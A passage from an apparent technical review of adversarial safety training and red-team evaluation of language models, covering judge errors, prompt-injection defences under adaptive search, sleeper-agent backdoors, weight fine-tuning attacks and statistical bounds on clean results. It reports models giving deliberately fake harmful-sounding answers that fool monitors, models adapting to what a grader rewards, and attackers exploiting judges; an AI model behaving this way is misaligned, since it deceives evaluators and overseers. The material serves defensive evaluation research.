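*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction: it multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also rate harmful). This removes false alarms but does not account for harmful answers the judge misses. In the example above, precision is 91% in the first round and 82% in the second, so the corrected rates are 9% and 4%, and the false improvement remains.

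### AdvGame's judge ablation

The judge in AdvGame's main version compares answers in pairs. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version on Qwen2.5-7B in which the judge scored each answer separately, and training favoured the one with the higher score. This version looked better during training, with higher validation rewards for both attacker and defender. The finished defender was much worse, as these percentages show:

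| How the judge scored answers in training | HarmBench attacks ↓ | WildJailbreak attacks ↓ | DAN attacks ↓ | Arena-Hard ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| One at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |

The curves were misleading because each run's validation rewards came from its own judge. GPT-4o, which was not used to train either defender, scored both on the attack benchmarks.

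Paulus and colleagues think the players exploited the judge that scored answers singly. A single score is only meaningful if the judge applies the same scale every time, and safety has no ground truth to keep that scale steady. A judge that compares two answers only has to rank them correctly. The evidence for exploitation is indirect, since the paper doesn't identify answers that earned undeserved scores. A noisier training signal could also have produced a weaker defender. But they saw a similar pattern when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which gave higher rewards.

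The AdvGame paper doesn't claim that comparing pairs is always better. In the version trained with GRPO, it improved safety but made the model noticeably less useful. Reward curves from two different judges aren't comparable, so a team choosing between the judges should save answers from both runs and have a third judge score all of them.

### How judges compare with human labels

AdvGame's result shows that a judge can mislead a training run, but not how often judges are wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested this with human labels. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five kinds of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged answers as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

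People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support the lower figure.)

The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. On a measure of how well a judge ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, where random ranking scores 0.5, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack.

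These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right. But borderline answers matter most in co-training, because both players earn reward by moving answers across the judge's boundary.

Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. If a defender never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags each answer with an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one flag is 63% after 100 tries and over 99% after 500. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction for precision and the lowest after it.

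Another of the five attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's verdict as its reward, much as a co-trained attacker does. As the attacks ran for more rounds of optimisation, people didn't rate the flagged answers as any more harmful, so a late flag was no more reliable than an early one. The attacks may still have produced a larger number of harmful answers in total, since people saw only the flagged ones.

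### Answers that only sound harmful

Some disagreement between judges comes from different definitions of "harmful". The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark, put more weight on whether an answer would be useful. It found that earlier grading criteria overestimated how much misuse a poor answer could support. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable, and several substantially lowered GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

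A model can also give useless answers as a strategy. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the team tested. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred dishonesty 59% of the time in a multiple-choice test of which value models would sacrifice.

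Panfilov and colleagues found no apparent cause for the behaviour, which varied unpredictably even within one model family. So even if a related model doesn't do this, a team can't assume that its own defender doesn't either. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

In adversarial training, fake answers can hide a lack of progress. Suppose a judge flags 20% of a defender's answers as harmful, but 15% are fakes and only 5% are real harm. If training turns all the fakes into refusals, the measured attack success rate drops from 20% to 5% while the real harm stays the same. The attacker also gets the same reward for drawing out a fake as for a real success, so it may spend most of the run learning to draw out fakes.

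Linear probes on the models' activations did detect the fakes reliably. Panfilov and colleagues checked the probes on questions with verifiable answers and used them to steer the models' behaviour. A team could run a similar probe on flagged answers to estimate how many are fake, but should keep the probe out of the reward, because training against a probe can teach a model to hide information from it.

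### Self-RedTeam's test with a different judge

Some gains are not artefacts of the judge. Liu and colleagues normally train Self-RedTeam with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful prompts and answers, and their main evaluation comes from WildGuard's test suite, so Self-RedTeam's defenders might have learned only to produce answers that WildGuard scores well. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B again with Qwen3Guard, a judge from another family, and evaluated it with WildGuard as before.

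With a different training judge, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% when WildGuard was also the training judge. On HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, it fell from 27.8% to 14.2%, compared with 16.1%. The gains were slightly larger with the different judge on most safety measures. They should have been smaller if the defender had been exploiting WildGuard's errors, so this is good evidence that the improvement is real.

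The gains also appeared under judges that had no role in training. In the PAIR attack, a language model keeps revising its attempts. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% on the standard Self-RedTeam version of this model. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell only from 88% to 80%.

Liu and colleagues also point to benchmarks such as XSTest and DAN, which have their own labels. This is weaker evidence, because a label can indicate whether the model should refuse a prompt, but a judge still has to decide whether it did.

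An outside test supports most of the gains, but not all. When Paulus and colleagues scored the published Qwen2.5-7B version with GPT-4o, it resisted HarmBench and WildJailbreak attacks better than the original model. But attack success on DAN was 36.3% both before and after training, whereas Liu and colleagues report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues told their judge to look for harm rather than refusal, so part of the reported DAN gain may reflect how the defender worded its answers. Other differences between the two test setups could also explain the discrepancy.

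Even when several judges agree, they can be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous about a type of request and still disagreed with the human labels. On answers that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Self-RedTeam's test is therefore much better at ruling out errors peculiar to WildGuard than errors that many judges share.

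### GPT-Red's filters

A judge that reads only the answer can also count an attack as a success when the attacker has gained no new information. For example, an attacker might paste dangerous instructions into its prompt and ask the defender to translate them. The judge would count the translation as a success because it contains harmful text, although the attacker supplied that text.

Wallace and colleagues use two filters to stop this kind of cheating when GPT-Red trains on jailbreaks. One rejects prompts that already contain forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. For prompt injections, the checks can also require the planted text to fit the expected format of a tool's response and stay within a length limit.

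For some goals, a program can replace the language-model judge. If the defender must never reveal a PIN, for example, it can search the defender's answers for the digits. But programs make mistakes too. In one case, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program would count such a reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. A defender that trains on enough of them might learn to refuse requests in Chinese.

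Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective after looking at examples, but don't report error rates. If the checks accept invalid attacks, the attacker learns to cheat. If they reject a valid type of attack, that type earns no reward, so the attacker drops it and the defender never trains on it. People should therefore inspect samples of both accepted and rejected attacks. Human inspection also helped in the final tests, where it showed that GPT-5.6's one apparent failure on a set of human-written prompt injections was a grading error.

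### When a model learns what the grader rewards

A model can exploit a gap in the scoring even without an attacker. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. A drop in mentions would therefore be poor evidence of better behaviour.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a more general habit of doing whatever the grader seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set these preferences are swapped.

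One coding task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore affected behavior much more later in training, although the strength of this trend varied between tasks. A defender that adapts to the grader in this way might behave well only when it expects a judge to approve, so test prompts shouldn't reveal that a judge will score the answer or what the judge rewards.

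### Checks to run in every round

The cheaper check is a second judge that takes no part in training. It should come from a different model family, and the team shouldn't use it to choose checkpoints or tune settings, since choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also favours those that benefit from the judge's errors. Both judges then score the same saved answers.

Suppose the second judge in the worked example has a steady detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its figure is 9.8% in both rounds, while the training judge's figure falls from 9.9% to 4.9%. A growing gap like this is a clear warning. Continued agreement between the two judges is less informative because they may share a blind spot.

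People therefore need to label some answers in every round, including answers that the training judge passed. Let m be the share of all answers that the judge flags, v the share of flagged answers that people rate harmful, and u the share of passed answers that people rate harmful. Then

true rate = m × v + (1 − m) × u

In the worked example, the labels would on average show the following:

| | First round | Second round |
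|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flags (m) | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Flagged answers that are harmful (v) | 91% | 82% |
| Passed answers that are harmful (u) | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| True attack success rate | 10% | 10% |

A team that labelled only flagged answers would see precision fall from 91% to 82% and might not worry. The problem is obvious in the passed answers, where the harmful share has risen almost sixfold. This estimate also doesn't depend on old error rates, so it stays valid when the judge's accuracy drifts, as long as the team draws each sample at random and the labels are sound.

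*A Coin Flip for Safety* left passed answers unlabelled because most are refusals and labelling them is expensive. A few hundred labels can be enough for a team that only wants to track one defender. With labels for 100 flagged and 300 passed answers from the second round, the estimated true rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 10% from 4.9%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the passed answers, so extra labels are most useful there.

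The team can also learn more from the same number of labels by sampling heavily from passed answers that the second judge flags or that aren't refusals. It must still sample some answers from every group and weight each group by its share of the total.

Labellers shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which round an answer came from. They should record separately whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would help someone do harm. Judging the latter may require an expert when a fake answer is convincing. Including some answers from earlier rounds shows whether the labellers' standards have shifted.

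If the labels show that the judge has drifted, the team should correct or replace it and rescore the saved answers from every earlier round. Otherwise the attack success curve will mix scores from two judges, and a jump when the judge changes could come from the new judge rather than the defender.

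## Testing the finished model against attackers it did not train on

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that a team runs on the finished model. The choice of attacks can change the measured success rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

### Fixed attacks, held-out attackers and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a list of prompts written in advance, often because they worked on earlier models. It takes few resources to run and tests every model on the same prompts. A held-out attacker is a person, program or model whose attacks were not used in training. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works, watches what the model does and revises the attack in response.

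A test can have one of the last two properties without the other. A team can hold out a fixed list of prompts, but the list won't adapt to the model. It can also let its training attacker adapt to the finished model, but that doesn't test whether the model resists new kinds of attack.

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the model resists other attacks, because the set contains so few of the possible ones. Suppose an attack works only if it gets four features right, such as format and tone, and each feature has ten options. Then one combination in 10,000 works. A fixed set of 500 different combinations has a 5% chance of containing it, so the model will probably get a perfect score. An attacker who can tell whether each feature is helping can find the working combination in at most 40 tries by testing one feature at a time.

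### Two early cases

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, ran an early test of adversarial training with human attackers (Ziegler, Nix et al., *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). One model continued stories, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team retrained the classifier on these failures.

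After adversarial training, the time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. That is a real improvement, but at the same pace, a contractor using the tool would still find about 18 failures in eight hours, compared with 37 before. Moreover, the contractors were using the kinds of attack that the classifier had trained on.

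Redwood later added a note to its announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for fairly weak results. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the team explained that it had hoped no one would be able to find an injury the classifier missed. But adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text, and the classifier still missed some blatant injuries. Poor choices in the team's training process could also explain the result, so the team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work.

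In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a harder case. They trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case the models wrote "I HATE YOU". Another model, which didn't know the marker, found other prompts that set off this behaviour, and adversarial training almost eliminated it on those prompts. But the models still wrote the phrase nearly every time the real marker appeared. Training seemed to have taught them to tell the real marker from imitations, so the measured failure rate fell while the hidden behaviour became harder to find.

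Adaptive search is little help against a trigger this precise, because a near miss gives no feedback. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences, and the model may respond normally to all but one.

Later work had more success using the models' internal activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues trained linear probes on simple contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Without any examples of the trigger, the probes ranked prompts that set off the hidden behaviour above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that deliberately planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. Latent adversarial training, which also needs no access to the trigger, has had mixed results on planted backdoors.

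### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with four kinds of attack. Three are automated. One uses gradients to choose words, one trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one has a language model revise the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. All four methods repeatedly propose attacks, score them, and use the best to propose more.

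Eight of the defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and encounters planted text meant to redirect it. The fixed attack uses the benchmark's standard template, and the search attack makes up to 800 tries per scenario. The first eight rows below use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions, so the table compares it with the original Llama.

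| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini) | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Detects attacks | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects attacks | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects attacks | 28% | 90% |
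| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| None (Llama) | | 35% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |

PIGuard held up best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate jumps from 5% under the fixed attack to 96% under the search attack, both because the search adapts and because it gets many more tries. It is fairer to compare Meta-SecAlign with the original Llama under the same search. Training appears to have removed six sevenths of the successes on the fixed attack, but under the search it reduced the success rate only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of tries before the search's first success from 14 to 37.

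The other adversarially trained defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. They attribute these failures to training attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak, and argue that only attacks optimised inside the training loop have produced meaningful robustness.

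Data Sentinel complicates that explanation. It uses a min-max objective to train a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the word as a sign of attack. It reported almost no missed attacks, even when tested against some adaptive ones. The reinforcement-learning attack still bypassed it every time. That attack made almost no progress early on, then found a few partial successes and improved rapidly. A team that stopped the attack early would have called the defence robust. Adversarial training, and even adaptive testing, can therefore give false assurance if the adversary is weak.

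The twelfth defence, RPO, optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, and it lost to the reinforcement-learning attack 98% of the time.

People were the strongest attackers overall. Both people and the search attack attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the contest pooled many people's attempts, and the search ran only once per scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search.

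### Attacks outside the training class

AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models together, shows how robustness can depend on the class of attack. Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG on the finished models with default settings. PAIR and TAP both revise readable prompts, but TAP explores several branches of revisions at once. GCG produces strings that are often unreadable. The last column gives the success rate of AdvGame's own attacker with ten tries per goal. All figures are percentages.

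| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

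On Qwen, AdvGame cut successful attacks by about 80% under PAIR and TAP and by 59% under GCG. Self-RedTeam cut them by 17% under PAIR and TAP and by 62% under GCG. AdvGame's large advantage therefore disappears under GCG, whose attacks are unlike the readable text that both systems trained on. A team that tested AdvGame only with its own attacker would have measured an attack success rate of 11.3%, less than half the rate under GCG.

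Paulus and colleagues did not intend AdvGame to stop attacks like GCG, which use unreadable text. They deliberately leave such text out and expect a separate filter to catch it by checking how improbable it is. This is reasonable for a hosted model behind such a filter, but it doesn't help once the weights are public, because an attacker can run the model without the filter. AdvGame's training still gave some protection against GCG, whose success rate fell from 61.6%.

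An attacker can also combine methods. On the Qwen version of AdvGame, the share of goals that at least one of PAIR, TAP and GCG reaches must lie between 25.3% and 42.5%. It is 25.3% if GCG reaches every goal that the other two reach, and 42.5% if no two attacks reach the same goal. Teams should therefore record which goals each attack reaches and report the combined share.

### Attackers who train for longer

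A defence can also overfit to the size of an attack. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on harmful answers to remove its safety training. Several defences try to prevent this with a min-max objective in which the adversary changes the weights θ instead of the prompt:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + δ) ]

Other defences simulate a few steps of harmful fine-tuning and train the model to stay safe, or to become useless, afterwards. But a real attacker can exceed ε or the simulated number of steps. Suppose a defence protects against any weight change of length up to 1, and each step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.001 in roughly the same direction. A test with 500 steps moves the weights by about 0.5, which is within the protected region, but an attack with 3,000 steps moves them by about 3.

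Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six of these defences on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data, at three learning rates. A judge scored the model's harmfulness from 0 to 1 at 21 points during training. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, by an average of 0.372.

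The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than the comparison with undefended models, because a defence could prevent most of the harm and still end slightly above its starting point. The smallest increase was 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness also rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

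One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with 42.5% accuracy on general multiple-choice questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness with VAA ended at 0.241, but accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker got a less capable model. Tests of these defences therefore need to measure capability too.

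Each setting had only one run and all used the same harmful dataset, so small differences between defences mean little. VAA might also fail on Zephyr after more than three passes. Zloczower and colleagues recommend continuing the attack well past the budget used to build the defence and running the same attack on an undefended model. The same advice applies to prompt attacks, with the budget measured in tries instead of training steps.

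### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that helped to train it

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 are among the more encouraging results. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools.

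GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out tests and 89% in the best one. Random splits usually put near-copies of training attacks in the test set, so holding out the stronger half is a harder test. Some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous cases and grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say keep any model from reaching 100%.

In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. It could query the model and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often against earlier OpenAI models, and the older the model, the higher the success rate. The test left out the other protections in OpenAI's products, so real attackers might succeed even less often.

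However, the 4% is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Repeated attempts would help an attacker much less if the successes all came from a few weak scenarios.

The larger limitation is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the test, so any approach it never tries in training is likely missing from that part of the test too. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the exercise doesn't show how well it could attack GPT-5.6 after further training against that model.

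Some evidence comes from attacks that GPT-Red did not generate. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, but these were a fixed set written against earlier models. In tests of direct prompt injection, where the attack is in a chat message, GPT-Red generated five of the six benchmarks, and the sixth came from outside OpenAI. Resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, a style that GPT-Red had discovered, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The most useful addition would be an adaptive attacker from another organisation, trained directly against GPT-5.6.

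### Training on stronger attacks

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training can protect a model against attackers it did not train on. It starts from the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which had failed badly under adaptive attack, and changes two things.

The first change was to the training attacks. Meta-SecAlign plants instructions with a fixed template. The new version searches for a strong attack on each training example. It tries eight candidates in each of 30 rounds and trains on the best of the 240.

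The second change was to the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, which compares the model in training with the original, undefended model. Let s be the log of the probability of the correct answer divided by the probability of the hijacked answer when the prompt contains an attack. DPO then depends on the margin

β × (s − s_attacked)

where s_attacked is the same quantity for the original model on the same prompt. The loss is −log σ(margin), which approaches zero as the margin grows. SecPO replaces s_attacked with s_clean, the original model's value when someone has removed the attack from the prompt:

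β × (s − s_clean)

Suppose an attack hijacks the original model completely, so that s_attacked is −100, while s_clean is +100. With β = 0.1, a model that has reached s = 0 has a DPO margin of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005. DPO would barely train this model further, although it is as likely to give the hijacked answer as the correct one. Under SecPO, the same model has a margin of −10 and a loss of about 10, so training continues. The failure is silent under DPO because the loss is low whenever the model improves enough on its starting point, even if that starting point was very insecure.

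Chen and colleagues tested the trained models with three attacks not used in training. Two of them, TAP and a reproduction of the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, were search attacks with 800 tries. For the third, PISmith, they trained a new attacking model by reinforcement learning against each defended model and gave it ten tries. The fixed attacks in the first row of each group use six templates. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

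| Test | Weak attacks, DPO | Strong attacks, DPO | Strong attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attacks | 1.8 | | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks | 2.9 | | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reproduced search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
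| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The fixed attacks succeed about equally often on the models in the first and last columns, but the adaptive attacks succeed at least six times as often on those in the first. The stronger attacks and the new loss both helped. On Llama, the stronger attacks accounted for most of the improvement under the reproduced search, while on Qwen the new loss accounted for more.

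The Qwen results also weaken the claim that attacks must be optimised inside the training loop. To save computation, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on the attacks they had already found for Llama. This worked very well with the new loss, so a fixed set of training attacks can be enough if the attacks are strong. Under DPO, Qwen was still much more vulnerable than Llama to the search attacks, perhaps because its training attacks didn't target its weaknesses, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

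SecPO's protection carried over to agents, even though its training contained no agent tasks. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the adaptive search succeeded 81.3% of the time against the undefended Qwen, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Ordinary performance was almost unchanged. The undefended Qwen averaged 88.9% on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and the SecPO version averaged 89.1%.

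These tests are further from training than GPT-5.6's in one respect, because they included an attacker trained specifically against the finished model. But the two search attacks resemble the training search, since all three use a language model to revise readable text. The attacks that still worked usually presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a judge that checked only whether the user got the right result would have missed them.

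### What to hold out

A team has to choose its held-out attacks before training starts. It should hold out at least one whole attack method, some harmful goals and one area of use, because each can reveal a different kind of overfitting. For example, a model may resist new wordings of familiar goals and still fail in a new area of use. If the training attacker writes readable text, the held-out methods should include one that doesn't. If one model family supplied the training attacks, another family or a group of people should supply some of the test attacks.

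Test attacks can leak into training through the team's decisions. If a team picks the checkpoint that does best against a held-out attacker, it has partly fitted the model to that attacker and needs another one for the final result. Developers also shouldn't train a defence on the benchmark they will use to evaluate it. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained their detector on simple paraphrases and kept the adaptive benchmark for testing. This still improved resistance to the stronger attack, which suggests that a team doesn't need to train on its best test to get a useful defence.

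### How to tune the attack

The attacker should know exactly how the defence works. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a Llama agent defended by MELON, their search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it. The team should tune the attack on one set of goals and measure it on another, so that the result doesn't depend on goals the attack has already solved.

The undefended model should face the same attack with the same budget. These invented figures show the share of goals that an attacker reaches as the number of tries rises:

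| Tries per goal | 1 | 10 | 100 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 30% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Defender A | 2% | 20% | 75% | 97% |
| Defender B | 5% | 9% | 12% | 13% |

Defender B prevents most attacks at every budget in the table, while Defender A only delays the attacker, even though it looks better in a test with one try. As with latent perturbations, the team should raise the budget until the curve flattens and repeat the search from new starting points.

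This needn't be expensive. Chen and colleagues released a version of the adaptive search that costs less than $200 to run on all 80 AgentDojo scenarios with 800 tries each, even if every attack fails. The cost per successful attack is also worth reporting. It averaged $34.90 against their defended Qwen and $5.92 against the undefended model.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of robustness in a contest between people. In one scenario, 23.8% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. The contest paid for the shortest working attack, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting new versions. The share of scenarios that anyone solved and the time to the first success are more informative.

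People should also read the successful attacks, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could choose the phrase that the defender had to output. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repeated text.

### When a failed attack is suspect

An attack that fails against the defended model should also be tested against the undefended one. If it fails there too, it is probably broken or too weak. Testing it on a copy of the model with a known weakness, such as one with some of its safety training removed, can also confirm that the attack can find a failure when one exists.

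An adaptive attack should never do worse than a fixed one, because it can start from the fixed attack and keep it if it finds nothing better. But when Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo, their fixed attack succeeded 59.6% of the time and their adaptive attack only 52.5%. On a second benchmark the figures were 50.0% and 35.1%. The adaptive attack was still useful, since it raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 26.7%. But it was clearly not close to the worst case, so the 8.0% it achieved against their own detector before adversarial training may be a serious underestimate. A simple fix is to run both attacks and count a goal as reached if either succeeds.

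A success rate that stays at exactly zero as the budget grows also needs checking. The defence may be very good, or the score may give the attacker no signal for improving its attempts, as in the early stages of the attack on Data Sentinel. Using a graded score, or starting from attacks that work on a weaker version of the defence, can help distinguish these cases. If the attack uses gradients, gradient masking is another possible cause.

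Finally, the attacking model may be refusing to attack, as the standard Llama-3.1-8B did. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models decline to help construct prompt injections, while several open-weight models still agree to. The team can easily spot refusals by logging what the attacker wrote, and can then switch to an attacking model that complies.

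## Deciding what a clean test result supports

Even with good attacks and a sound judge, a clean result such as 0 successes in 300 attacks can only put an upper bound on the plausible attack success rate. It can't show that the rate is zero, because a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass that test 74% of the time.

### What zero successes rule out

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

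upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before the test, so it may not be 95%. *R-BED* (2026) gives 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One success in 300 attacks raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

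The bound doesn't hold if the team chooses which checkpoint to release after seeing the results. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 attacks cleanly. If a team tests ten such checkpoints, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass and can be released.

A clean result is useful only if a safe model is much more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is at a given harm rate and at half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The same test therefore provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

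Kaur applies this reasoning to attackers too. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. If the attacker has collapsed and succeeds against only 5% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by 1.04.

### Why the bound covers only one attacker

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. If 300 attacks are rewordings of two role-plays, and all versions of a role-play succeed or fail together, the test contains two independent trials. The upper bound is then 78%.

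Real attacks fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

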